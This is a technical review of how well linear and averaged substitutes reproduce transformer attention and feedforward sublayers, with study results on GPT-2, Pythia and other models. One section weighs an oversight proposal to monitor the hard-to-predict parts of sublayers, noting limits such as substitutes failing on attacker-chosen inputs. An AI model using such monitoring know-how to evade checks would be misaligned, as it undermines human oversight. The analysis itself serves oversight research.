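# Which Transformer Sublayers Are Hardest to Predict, and What That Means for Oversight

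## Attention, feedforward blocks and what it means to predict them

A transformer is the neural network design behind nearly all current language models, including ChatGPT and Claude. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector of numbers, and passes those vectors through a stack of layers. It then assigns a probability to every possible next token. Each layer has two sublayers. Attention moves information between token positions, and the feedforward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), transforms the vector at each position separately.

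Researchers have tried to replace both sublayers with simpler functions, partly to reduce the compute models need and partly to understand them. If a simple function can replace most of what one sublayer does, perhaps people trying to catch a model misbehaving should look mainly at the other. Whether that follows depends a good deal on what "replace" means, and researchers use the idea in at least four ways.

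### One layer, two additions

The vector at each position runs through the whole model, and every sublayer reads it and adds something to it. This running vector is the residual stream. With h for the stream as it enters a layer, the layer computes

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and h″ goes on to the next layer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the layer in essentially this way and draw the consequence: at any depth, the stream equals the original token embedding plus the outputs of every sublayer so far. That makes it natural to ask what each sublayer contributed, and what would happen if something else had contributed instead. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own,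 and whatever one layer writes stays there until another layer deletes it.

Each layer's attention adds its output to the residual stream before the feedforward block reads it, so an error in a substitute for attention reaches that layer's feedforward block as well as all later layers.

The equations omit layer normalisation, a step before each sublayer that subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Llama 2 and other newer models skip the subtraction and divide by the root mean square, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*.

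### Where a head looks and what it copies

An attention sublayer consists of several heads that run in parallel and whose outputs are added together. At a given position, each head computes how much weight to give each position it can attend to and what information to take from those positions.

One is where to look. The head multiplies the vector at the current position by a matrix to get a query, and multiplies the vectors at this and all earlier positions by another matrix to get keys. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score, and a softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The other is what to copy. The head passes the vector at each position through a value matrix and then an output matrix, and adds the weighted sum to the stream:

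output at position i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · (xⱼ W_V W_O)

Here aᵢⱼ is the weight that position i gives to position j, and xⱼ is the vector at j. If a head at "sat" gives weight 0.9 to "cat" and 0.1 to "The", it writes 0.9 times the transformed "cat" vector plus 0.1 times the transformed "The" vector.

Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment to show that a head's routing and copying steps are separable. They imagine running the model once, saving every head's attention weights, and running it again with those weights frozen. In the models they studied, which had only attention sublayers, the second run's output is a linear function of the tokens. So, layer normalisation aside, all the nonlinearity of attention is in the routing. The copying step is a fixed matrix, but a head's output can still surprise an observer because the head attended to an unusual position or because that position held unusual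 content.

### An induction head at work

The best-studied example of unusual routing is the induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines it by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head attends to the token that came after an earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and its output raises the probability of that token (copying).

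An induction head can help a model continue the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". In an early layer, a different head, which always attends one position back, writes into the stream at "sat" that the preceding token was "cat". In a later layer, the induction head forms a query from the second "cat". Its keys draw on what the earlier head wrote, so the best match is the position of "sat". The induction head copies from there, which makes "sat" more likely as the next token. This takes two heads in different layers, so a model with a single attention layer cannot do it this way.

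The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occur together in ordinary text. To find such heads, researchers feed a model a string of random tokens followed by a copy of the same string. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) uses a standard score, which is the average attention that each token in the copy gives to the token just after its first occurrence. A score near 1 means that the head puts almost all of its attention on those tokens when given such input.

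Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, which they defined as the fall in a model's loss as it gets further into a text. They had strong causal evidence for small attention-only models and mainly correlational evidence for large ones. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) later found a separate set of heads that copy whole words rather than single tokens. When they disabled the token-level heads, the models paraphrased passages they would otherwise have copied verbatim.

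Induction also takes up little of a model's attention. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) surveys all 1,024 attention heads in Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. After excluding "sinks", the uninformative positions that receive surplus attention weight, it finds that half of the remaining attention goes to the current token and the 64 positions before it. Induction, copying and some structural operations together account for about a tenth. Attention weight is a poor guide to importance, though, because a rare lookup can still determine an important token.

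### The feedforward block as a memory

The feedforward block holds about two thirds of a standard transformer layer's parameters and has a plainer design. One matrix expands the vector, typically to four times its width, a nonlinear function acts on each entry, and a second matrix brings the result back to the original width. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write it without constant terms as

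FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

and read the rows of K as keys and the rows of V as values. Each key is a pattern detector. The better the input matches a key, the more of the corresponding value the block adds to the stream.

Suppose a block has two memories and f is the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero. If an input scores 2 on the first key and −1 on the second, the block outputs twice the first value vector and nothing of the second. If the second score rises to 0.5, the block also adds half of the second value vector. A ReLU block is exactly linear as long as the same memories have positive scores, so all its nonlinearity comes from memories switching on or off. A block whose memories rarely switch between inputs will behave almost like a single matrix, which makes it less surprising that trained blocks differ widely in how linear they are.

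To find out what the memories hold, Geva and colleagues took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, sampled 160 keys, and collected the 25 text fragments that triggered each key most strongly. Graduate students looked for patterns in these fragments and found at least one for every key. The patterns covered 65 to 80 percent of the fragments. One key in the sixth layer responded to military text ending in "base" or "bases", and one in the sixteenth layer responded to text about television shows. Keys in the lower layers mostly responded to surface features such as a shared last word.

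A feedforward layer's output is a blend of hundreds of memories, so knowing what each key responds to does not yet tell anyone what the block will do. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 percent of the 4,096 memories in a layer, and in at least 68 percent of cases, the layer's top token was not the top token of any single memory in it. The individual memories are still fairly readable. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that they come close in readability to features from a separately trained network built for that purpose. Many current models use gated blocks, where the coefficient on each value is a product of two terms, so the original formula fits them only loosely.

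### Four meanings of "predictable"

The studies that try to reproduce a sublayer differ in what they let the predictor see.

Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, runs a frozen model over text, records the vectors that enter and leave a feedforward block, and solves for the matrix and constant that best predict the output from the input. This predictor receives the same input as the block and is limited only by being linear, so its error, apart from sampling error, is the nonlinear part of the block.

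In *Learning to Forget Attention*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) run a similar-sounding test on attention. They fit a linear map from the hidden state at one position to the attention output at that position. But attention also reads all the earlier positions, which this predictor doesn't see directly. A failure could mean that the computation is complicated, or just that the predictor lacked the information. They also use a different score, 1 − ‖a − â‖ / ‖a‖, where a is the true output, â the predicted one, and the bars denote length. An error half as long as the output scores 0.5. On the squared scale that Whipp uses, the same error would score 0.75 if the outputs average zero. Because both the tests and the scores differ, the two sets of numbers can't be compared directly to see which sublayer is "more linear".

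In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) predict a head's output from which tokens the context contains, ignoring their order. They first run the model over a large body of text and record how much attention each type of token gives to each other type when both are present, and what each type typically contributes when a head copies from it. For a new context, they look up the relevant averages and rescale them to sum to one.

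Suppose the context is "on the mat", the current token is "mat", and a head's average weights from "mat" are 0.10 to "on", 0.06 to "the" and 0.04 to itself. Rescaled to sum to 1, the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the prediction is the weighted average of the three tokens' typical contributions. Shuffling the words doesn't change the prediction. The mean-field deviation is the distance between the real output and the prediction, measured as one minus the cosine of the angle between them. It splits exactly into a part due to unusual routing (where the head attends) and a part due to the context altering the tokens' content (what the head copies).

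This predictor can't predict what an induction head does. At the second "cat", the head attends to "sat" because "cat" came just before it earlier in this text, and an average over other texts doesn't include that information.

**Leaving the sublayer out.** Here the predictor gets no input. The researcher deletes the sublayer's output, or replaces it with a constant, and measures how much worse the model gets. For example, *INCRT* (2026) cites a finding by Sun and colleagues that up to half the attention layers of Llama-2-70B can be removed without significant degradation. Removal tests whether the model needs the output, not whether the output can be predicted. A block that applies one fixed matrix is perfectly predictable, but the model may still collapse without it.

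**A sparse, readable model** predicts from the sublayer's full input and may be nonlinear, but it has to use a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time, in the hope that a person can say what each one means. Transcoders, which imitate feedforward blocks, are the main example. Any part of the sublayer's output that the features fail to reproduce remains as unexplained error.

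A component can be predictable in one of these senses but not in another. The induction head is hard to predict from averages, yet its mechanism can be described in a sentence or two and is among the best understood in the field. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review of removal experiments, notes that some heads with clear attention patterns were dispensable, while some with less readable patterns were critical.

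### R-squared, and why the loss may not care

The usual score for a fitted substitute is R-squared, the share of variance it explains:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is the true output, ŷ the predicted one, and ȳ the average of the true outputs. Suppose a sublayer outputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 on four tokens, and the substitute predicts 1.5, 1.5, 3.5 and 3.5. Every prediction is off by 0.5, so the squared errors add up to 1. Always guessing the average, 2.5, would give squared errors of 2.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 2.25, which add up to 5. R² is therefore 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. A perfect substitute scores 1, constant guessing scores 0, and on held-out text a bad substitute can fall below zero.

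Real outputs have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and the two sums run over all of them, so the coordinates that vary most dominate the score. If one coordinate has a variance of 900 and a hundred others have a variance of 1 each, a substitute that predicts the first perfectly and only the mean of each of the others scores 0.9.

A score like this also gives little information about how much the errors affect the model's predictions. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token, and a sublayer's output affects the loss only through what later layers do with it. For a small error e, the loss changes by roughly g · e, where g measures how steeply the loss rises in each direction. An error at right angles to g barely changes the loss, so a much smaller error along g can do more damage. Variance that a substitute leaves unexplained may therefore be noise that later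 layers don't use, or it may be the part that affects the loss.

Whipp measured both quantities in small models and found a large mismatch. In llama-160m, a linear map reproduces the first feedforward block with an R² of 0.96, but putting that map into the model raises its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 76 points from about 41. In GPT-2, the first block is less linear, with an R² of 0.79, yet the same swap raises perplexity by only 2.6 points. An R² of 0.96 still leaves an error about a fifth as large as the typical variation in the output, and an error that early in the network passes through every later layer.

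### The argument for watching the unpredictable part

The oversight proposal is attractive because a principled way to set aside half of every layer would help considerably in isolating which parts of a model are responsible for a given behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the difficulty of isolating these parts among the obstacles to safe AI. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also suggests that oversight may not require describing the whole network, if researchers can describe the components behind the worrying behaviour.

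Set out as an argument, the proposal has three premises:

1. A cheap substitute can check the computation that is predictable.
2. What needs watching lies in the remainder, the part that no simple substitute reproduces.
3. Tools exist that can read or change the computation there.

If all three hold, oversight should concentrate on whichever sublayer is harder to approximate.

The published methods closest to the sublayer proposal examine inputs rather than sublayers. In *Heuristic Arguments*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker proposes explaining a model's good performance on ordinary data through a limited set of internal features, then checking whether the same features explain its performance on a new input. If they don't, the model may be succeeding for a different reason, and the input should be flagged. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional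 Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) test how far a set of trusted samples can explain an output, and treat failure as a sign of anomaly. Both methods look for abnormal behaviour on a particular input. The sublayer proposal relies on weaker evidence, that a component is generally hard to approximate on average text. This is weaker because a component can be complicated without doing anything unusual.

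Using a substitute to check a sublayer with little compute works only if the substitute stays accurate on unusual inputs, including ones an attacker has chosen. Even then, agreement between the two shows only that the sublayer is behaving as usual. If its usual behaviour is harmful, a good substitute will reproduce that behaviour and the two will still agree.

The argument depends on the claim that trouble lies in the remainder. In support of it, Adler and colleagues found that the link between a head's attention and the content it moves hardly affects predictions of average behaviour, yet carries the computation specific to a context. A plan that a model forms in response to its particular situation would presumably depend on this kind of computation. But some safety-relevant properties have a very simple form, so a linear computation can still matter. Barez and colleagues describe work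 in which a single linear direction in the residual stream was enough to steer a model towards or away from refusing requests, though they caution that the model may also represent refusal elsewhere.

Wanting a sublayer that no substitute can approximate is in some tension with wanting to read it, because a sparse readable model is itself a substitute. Elhage and colleagues left feedforward blocks out of their 2021 analysis because they had had much less success in understanding them. The proposal is not outright contradictory, because a monitor can work without a full reconstruction. A probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, only has to detect one property, and it can succeed on a vector that nobody knows how to reconstruct.

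## Fitting linear substitutes to feedforward blocks

The simplest substitute for a feedforward block is a linear map that approximates the block's output from its input, without the nonlinearity. A good one also saves a lot of memory, because the two matrices in a standard block of width d hold about 8d² numbers, while a linear map holds d².

### How the fit works

For each block, Whipp records roughly 15,000 pairs of input and output vectors from Wikipedia text, keeps a fifth of them back for scoring, and fits the map to the rest. This takes no training, because the best linear map has an exact formula. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, give it in a form equivalent to

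W = Cov(x)⁻¹ · Cov(x, y)

b = ȳ − x̄W

where x is the input, y the output, and x̄ and ȳ their averages. The substitute then outputs xW + b.

With a single coordinate, this is the ordinary line of best fit. If a block only computes ReLU, the inputs −2, −1, 1 and 2 give the outputs 0, 0, 1 and 2. The best line is 0.5x + 0.75, with an R² of 0.91. For the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4, a line fits the same block perfectly. R² therefore depends on both the block and the text that researchers run through it. Finally, the researcher replaces the block with the map in the running model and measures how much perplexity rises.

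Belrose and Rigg also show that if the inputs follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the linear map can be computed from the block's weights and the inputs' mean and covariance. They tried a version of this on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. When they removed the linear map's four most important directions from the images, the network's own accuracy fell below 50 percent, so in this network, at least, the linear part was important to its accuracy.

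A linear substitute's score depends heavily on which output the researcher measures. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, reported linearity scores close to 0.99 for whole layers of GPT, Llama and other models. But they scored the residual stream after each layer, which is mostly the stream from before the layer. If the stream has a variance of 100 and the layer adds an unrelated output with a variance of 1, a substitute that adds nothing scores 0.99. When they subtracted the earlier stream, the scores fell considerably. Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022), in *How to Dissect a Muppet*, had avoided this problem by predicting each feedforward block's own output. In BERT, a Google model from 2018, their linear maps left 30 to 60 percent of the variance unexplained.

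### Thirty-six blocks in three small models

Whipp fitted linear maps to every feedforward block in the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Pythia-160m and llama-160m. All three models have 12 blocks and vectors of 768 numbers. GPT-2 and Pythia use the GELU activation function, a smoothed ReLU, while llama-160m has gated blocks. The table gives the R² of the best linear map on held-out tokens, with blocks numbered from zero.

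| Block | GPT-2 | Pythia-160m | llama-160m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 11 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

How linear a feedforward block is varies across models and across layers within a model. GPT-2's score falls from 0.996 at block 2 to 0.22 at block 8, while Pythia's rises over the same stretch. At block 1, the two models with the same size and activation function score 0.95 and 0.45. This variation already complicates the oversight proposal, which treats feedforward blocks as a single category that is either easy or hard to approximate.

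Whipp concludes that linearity is learned rather than architectural. The comparison of GPT-2 and Pythia rules out width, depth and activation function as the explanation, but the models differ in other ways. Balogh (2026) notes in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* that Pythia's attention and feedforward sublayers work in parallel on the same input, while GPT-2's run in sequence, and that the two models encode word positions differently. A cleaner test would train one architecture several times. Razzhigaev and colleagues come closer to that, because fine-tuning left the architecture unchanged and the layers became more linear in every model they fine-tuned.

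Each model's overall profile changes little across different kinds of text. Whipp repeated the fits on *Moby-Dick* and on a book of mathematical puzzles, and for each model the scores correlated at 0.95 or higher with those from Wikipedia. Scores for individual blocks are less reliable. GPT-2's block 10 scored 0.67 in the survey, 0.74 in a run with twice as many tokens, and 0.43 on average when Whipp split the data into five stretches and held out each in turn. The gap between 0.67 and 0.43 is nearly four times the standard deviation across those five stretches, so a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 between two of the less linear blocks may not mean much.

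Training the linear map by gradient descent, instead of solving for it, can make a block look much less linear than it is. GPT-2's block 1 is one of the model's most linear, and the exact map scores an R² of 0.95. Whipp's trained map had reached only 0.25 after 3,000 steps, which would have placed the block among the least linear. The block's inputs have about 30 million times more variance in their most variable direction than in their least variable one, and gradient descent learns the low-variance directions so slowly that it would have needed around 50,000 steps.

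Even the exact score can overstate how well a linear map fits a block. GPT-2's block 2 scores 0.996 almost entirely because of a single output direction with very large variance. When Whipp scored the 768 output coordinates separately, the median was only 0.16. Pythia's block 0 has a lower overall score, 0.92, but its median coordinate scores 0.89. Checking each block against its substitute would therefore cover most of what the Pythia block writes to the residual stream, but little of what the GPT-2 block writes outside that one direction.

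### What the linear map misses

If the remainder had a simple form, a slightly richer substitute could capture it. Products of pairs of inputs are an obvious candidate, since some features may matter only in combination. Whipp kept the best linear map fixed and added a small bilinear layer, which outputs weighted sums of 16 products, each multiplying two weighted sums of the inputs. Across the 36 blocks, the median gain in R² was under 0.01 and the largest was 0.13. The gain did not correlate with how much the linear map had missed. Even llama-160m, whose gated blocks multiply two terms by design, gained at most 0.08. A larger layer might do better, since 16 products are few next to the 3,072 hidden units in each of these blocks.

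In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh (2026) tried polynomials of degree 2 to 7 on GPT-2, with little more success. On the tenth of tokens where the linear map did worst, they explained at most 6 percent of what it left unexplained in layer 9 and 26 percent in layer 11. These fits used only the 50 highest-variance directions of the input. Using 100 gave similar results, but that still leaves out most of the 768 dimensions.

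Balogh attributes the poor fit to on-off decisions within the block, which smooth curves approximate badly. In layer 11, seven hidden units are each active on most tokens, and an eighth fires more often when fewer of those seven are active. It fires on 94.7 percent of tokens when none of the seven is active and on 0.5 percent when all of them are. How much the block's output helps prediction also varies with these units. Deleting that output raised perplexity by 43 percent on tokens where none of the seven was active, compared with 10 percent where all of them were.

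This fits the view of a feedforward block as a set of memories that switch on and off. But switching off the eighth unit alone changed perplexity by less than 0.1 percent, so it works more as an indicator than a control. Balogh also did not find the same neat arrangement in GPT-2 Medium or Large. Small models may use it because they have too few hidden units, a possibility Balogh also raises.

### What it costs to swap one block

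In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh directly measured the effect on perplexity in six models with 162 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Each figure below is the rise in perplexity when a linear map, fitted on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, replaces one feedforward block.

| Model | Cheapest layer | Most expensive layer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | layer 8, +1.6% | layer 23, +12.3% |
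| GPT-2 Large | layer 5, +0.4% | layer 31, +3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | layer 5, +8.6% | layer 2, +118% |
| Pythia-410M | layer 12, +3.1% | layer 6, +28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | layer 6, +7.4% | layer 2, +31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | layer 10, +1.9% | layer 0, +513% |

The GPT-2 Medium figures leave out layer 0, which Balogh describes as catastrophic to replace. Balogh sampled only five or six layers in each of the three smaller Pythia models. A few layers usually account for most of the damage, but their position varies between models. Replacing layer 0 severely damages Pythia-2.8B but degrades GPT-2 Large by only 1.8 percent.

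Balogh's and Whipp's measurements on Pythia-160m agree only in part. For layer 2, Balogh's 118 percent increase is about 53 points, close to Whipp's 56. For layer 0, Balogh's figure is about 8 points and Whipp's is 52. The two used different evaluation set-ups and slightly different fitting methods, but the gap at layer 0 is so large that one study's figure for a single swap is not strong evidence.

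Balogh then replaced the block at only some token positions. A gate, a logistic regression on the block's input, sends each position to either the linear map or the full block. To train the gate, Balogh recorded how much the linear map raised the next-token loss at each position, and generally labelled the half with the smallest increases as safe. In the GPT-2 models, such gates send 25 to 56 percent of positions to the linear map while perplexity rises by less than 1 percent. At 4 of the 23 layers Balogh tested in GPT-2 Medium, perplexity falls, by at most 0.1 percent.

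The gate is barely better than chance at telling safe positions from unsafe ones. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random safe position above a random unsafe one, is 0.54 to 0.61, and chance would be 0.5.

The gate still works because most of its mistakes barely raise the loss. At layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the median rise in loss is 0.003 and the 95th percentile is 0.45, so a small share of tokens accounts for most of the increase. The 1 percent standard is also easy to meet. If replacing a block everywhere degrades performance by 2 percent, replacing it at a random 40 percent of positions should degrade it by about 0.8 percent, which already meets the standard. At its best layers, the gate does only slightly better than random replacement.

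The rare tokens where the substitute fails badly are a problem for using it to check a block. A linear map that is nearly right on nineteen tokens out of twenty is good enough for saving compute, but someone monitoring the model would care about the twentieth, and a gate with an AUC of 0.6 does little to identify it.

The gate's limited signal seems to come from context. Balogh split the block's input into the token's own embedding and everything that earlier computation had added, then trained a gate on each part. At layer 23, the gate scored 0.605 with only the added part, 0.609 with both, and 0.567 with only the embedding. At layer 1, all three scores were within 0.005 of one another. The differences are small, and the added part may also encode the token's identity, so the split is not very clean.

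A test on new text gives better evidence. Balogh listed 221 tokens that had seemed to need the full block at layer 12 in one set of Wikipedia articles, then checked those that also appeared in other texts. In other Wikipedia articles, the damage from using the linear map on these tokens had a correlation of 0.04 with the original damage, and over a quarter of the tokens now did better with the linear map. In fiction, the correlation was −0.06. Some of this is probably noise, since a token needed only ten occurrences to make the list, and one or two large losses can dominate an average of ten. Still, a fixed list of difficult words would be of little use, because the same word can need the nonlinearity in one sentence but not in another.

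### A good fit can still damage the model

Whipp's R² scores average 0.79 across Pythia-160m's blocks and 0.57 across GPT-2's, which makes Pythia-160m look more linear. Balogh's measurements of the damage from linear substitution make the Pythia family look harder to linearise than the GPT-2 family. Both results can be right, because R² doesn't measure which parts of a block's output later layers depend on.

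Block 10 shows the same thing within Whipp's data. The linear map has an R² of 0.86 in Pythia and 0.67 in GPT-2, but substituting it raises perplexity by 12 points in Pythia and only 5.5 in GPT-2. Whipp gives no starting perplexity for Pythia, so the percentage rises can't be compared exactly. GPT-2 starts from about 64 in Whipp's set-up, which means Pythia would have to start above 140 for its percentage rise to be smaller. Balogh measured 45 for the same Pythia model, also on Wikipedia text.

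A poor fit can also do fairly little harm. In two blocks of TinyLlama-1.1B, the best linear map explains only 4 to 7 percent of the output's variance, far less than in any block of the three smaller models. Replacing either block with its map raises perplexity by 2.9 to 5.1 points from a baseline of 19.8, which is a real increase but a modest one for such a poor fit.

Small improvements in fit can also matter a lot. Adding Whipp's bilinear layer to the linear map for llama-160m's block 0 raises R² by only 0.002, yet replacing the block then increases perplexity by 43 points instead of 76. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) describes an extreme case in a model with 768-dimensional vectors. Eight directions held 95 percent of the variance, but keeping only those eight raised perplexity from 47 to 3,441.

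Ranking sublayers by R² doesn't show where the important computation happens. Under premise 2 of the oversight argument, what needs watching lies in the part of a sublayer's output that no simple substitute reproduces. If researchers measure that part by variance, they may focus on variation that the model barely uses.

### Replacing several blocks at once

The effect of replacing one block is a poor guide to the effect of replacing many. In GPT-2 Medium, replacing the feedforward block in any one of layers 2 to 15 raises perplexity by 1.6 to 2.5 percent. If those increases compounded, replacing twelve of these blocks would raise perplexity by at most about 34 percent. When Balogh replaced twelve together, perplexity rose by 246 percent.

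This is probably because each map was fitted to inputs from an intact model. Once an earlier block is replaced, later substitutes receive inputs unlike the ones they were fitted to. *Variance Is Not Importance* tracked this in Mistral 7B by replacing whole layers (attention and feedforward together) with linear maps. Replacing only the last layer raised perplexity by 1.71 points. Replacing five layers in sequence raised it by 151 points, and R² fell from 0.94 to 0.60.

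This is mainly a problem for model compression. A substitute that runs alongside the real block as a check receives the same input as the real block, so errors don't build up from layer to layer.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Large Language Models through Partially Linear Feed-Forward Network*, tried a cruder substitute in Falcon-7B, replacing the GELU function in the feedforward blocks with a straight line and leaving the weight matrices unchanged. Accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 75 percent to zero. A partial version worked much better. About 65 percent of a typical hidden unit's inputs fall within a fifth of its full range, so their system uses a line over a range where inputs are concentrated and recomputes the true value for inputs outside it. This cut the feedforward parameters by up to 80 percent. At a setting that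 made the model 1.6 times faster, accuracy fell by 10.9 percent.

*From Layers to Submodules* (2026) presents another compression method that replaces only selected feedforward blocks. It fits the substitutes by least squares and has them all take their input through a shared set of high-variance directions. This saves parameters but assumes that the high-variance directions are the ones that matter. The eight-direction result gives some reason to doubt that assumption.

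Letting the rest of the model adapt helps a lot. Balogh replaced GPT-2 Medium's middle blocks one at a time, with 50 training steps after each, and had replaced five before perplexity returned to its original level. In a longer run with four linear blocks, perplexity fell to 10.2 percent below the original, then to 13.5 percent below with continued training. Balogh takes this as evidence that the nonlinear blocks in those layers had been "actively harmful". The control experiment doesn't support this, because fine-tuning the model with every block intact lowered perplexity further, by 14.8 percent. A gated version trained with the same compute as the control lowered it by 17.3 percent, but this version mixed the linear maps with the original blocks, which still supplied about a third of the output. That result suggests at most that those four layers have more nonlinearity than necessary.

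### Larger models and mixtures of experts

The largest model in which the degradation from replacing each block individually has been measured is Pythia-2.8B, which is tiny by current standards. Within the Pythia family, the median degradation falls as the models grow, but at layer 0 it rises in the larger models, with values of 17, 10, 27 and 513 percent from the smallest model to the largest. TinyLlama's very low R² also doesn't suggest that larger blocks are generally more linear. Hu and colleagues did find that hidden units in Falcon-40B receive inputs in about as narrow a range as those in Falcon-7B, so partial linear substitutes, which are very different from one fixed map per block, may also work at that size.

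*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* reproduces the outputs of models up to Qwen 3 14B with linear maps, but it computes new maps for every input. This is much easier than fitting one map in advance, as the ReLU block shows. Once we know which memories are on, the block is a single matrix, and the hard part is knowing which ones will be on. Because the paper's maps exist only after the model has run, they can help explain what it did but can't predict what it will do with the next input.

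Neither Whipp nor Balogh fitted linear maps to a mixture-of-experts model, a design common among large current models. In these models, a router sends each token to a few of many separate feedforward blocks, called experts. One linear map for the whole sublayer would have to average over experts that may do different things. Fitting one map per expert seems a fairer test, but the router's choice would still need its own substitute. Balogh's weak gate suggests that such choices can be hard to predict with little compute.

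## Predicting attention outputs from the token's own state and from averages

A feedforward block uses only the vector at one position, so a linear substitute can take the same input. Attention also uses the vectors at earlier positions, so researchers who want a substitute that takes little compute have to choose what information to include. They have mostly used either the vector at the current position or each head's average behaviour over a large body of text.

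### Predicting attention from one position

Shihab and colleagues used 10 million tokens of web text to train a linear map for each attention sublayer of GPT-2 and GPT-2 Medium. Each map predicts the sublayer's output from the token's own state at the current position. They scored predictions by dividing the length of the error by the length of the true output and subtracting the result from 1, so a perfect prediction scores 1 and always predicting zero scores 0.

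| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

They conclude that "88% of attention operations" retrieve information that was already predictable from the hidden state. They don't derive this figure separately, and it equals the plain mean of 0.84 and 0.92. But an average score doesn't measure the share of operations that are predictable. The average would be 0.88 if the map reproduced 88 percent of the outputs perfectly and predicted zero for the rest, which would fit their conclusion. It would also be 0.88 if every prediction were wrong by 12 percent of the output's length, which would not fit it.

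Their scores for individual heads come closer to a count of redundant heads. They found that 34 percent of heads are highly redundant (above 0.8), 41 percent are partly predictable (0.5 to 0.8), and 25 percent score below 0.5, which they describe as novel retrieval. That a third of heads are highly redundant is a much weaker claim than 88 percent. Even if every head scored at the top of its band, the average would be 0.34 × 1 + 0.41 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.79, which is below the overall score of either model. The overall scores can be higher because a sublayer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, so heads that write long vectors count for more, and errors in different heads can cancel.

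A high score also doesn't mean that attention is unnecessary. Beyond the first layer, the hidden state already contains information that earlier heads copied to that position. Suppose an early head copies "sat" to the second "cat" in "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", and a later head copies it again. The later head's output may then be predictable from the hidden state, but only because the earlier head had already copied "sat" there.

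### Attention sinks and constant outputs

A head's attention weights have to sum to one, even when no earlier position is relevant. *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a 2026 survey, describes a common explanation that the surplus weight collects on a few fixed positions called attention sinks, usually the first token. Adler and colleagues found that the first position receives an average of 40 percent of the attention in GPT-2 and Gemma-2 2B, 49 percent in Qwen-3-14B, and 65 percent in two Llama 3 models.

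*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces GPT-2's sink to three interacting parts: a learned bias in the queries, the first feedforward block's effect on the position encoding, and the structure of the key matrix. Disrupting any one of them weakens, removes or moves the sink. A feedforward block therefore helps create one of the most regular patterns in attention. Sinks also occur in models that lack one or another of these parts, so the mechanism varies between architectures.

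The first token can attend only to itself. If every text starts with the same special token, the vector at that position is the same in every text, and a head that gives it a fixed weight will add the same vector every time. This constant is usually small because the vectors that heads copy from sinks are usually short. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) finds that they are 3 to 10 times shorter than a typical value vector in the same head. *Contribution Weights* (2026) finds that they also point against the vectors of ordinary tokens, so a sink partly cancels the rest of the head's output. But a sink with a long value vector can dominate a head's output at many positions, as *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

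GPT-2 has another source of constant output, a fixed bias vector that its value step adds. Because the attention weights sum to one, a head always outputs this full bias, wherever it attends. Adler and colleagues report that a head's average outputs for different token types share a large common offset, which they subtract before ranking heads.

Shihab and colleagues' formula doesn't subtract the average output, which can make a poor prediction look good. Suppose every attention output is the sum of a constant vector of length 10 and a vector of length 1, at right angles to it, that changes from token to token and averages to zero. A map that predicts only the constant vector has an error of length 1, while the output has a length of √101, or about 10.05. The formula gives this map a score of 1 − 1/10.05, or about 0.90. The map's centred R² is 0, because it always predicts the average.

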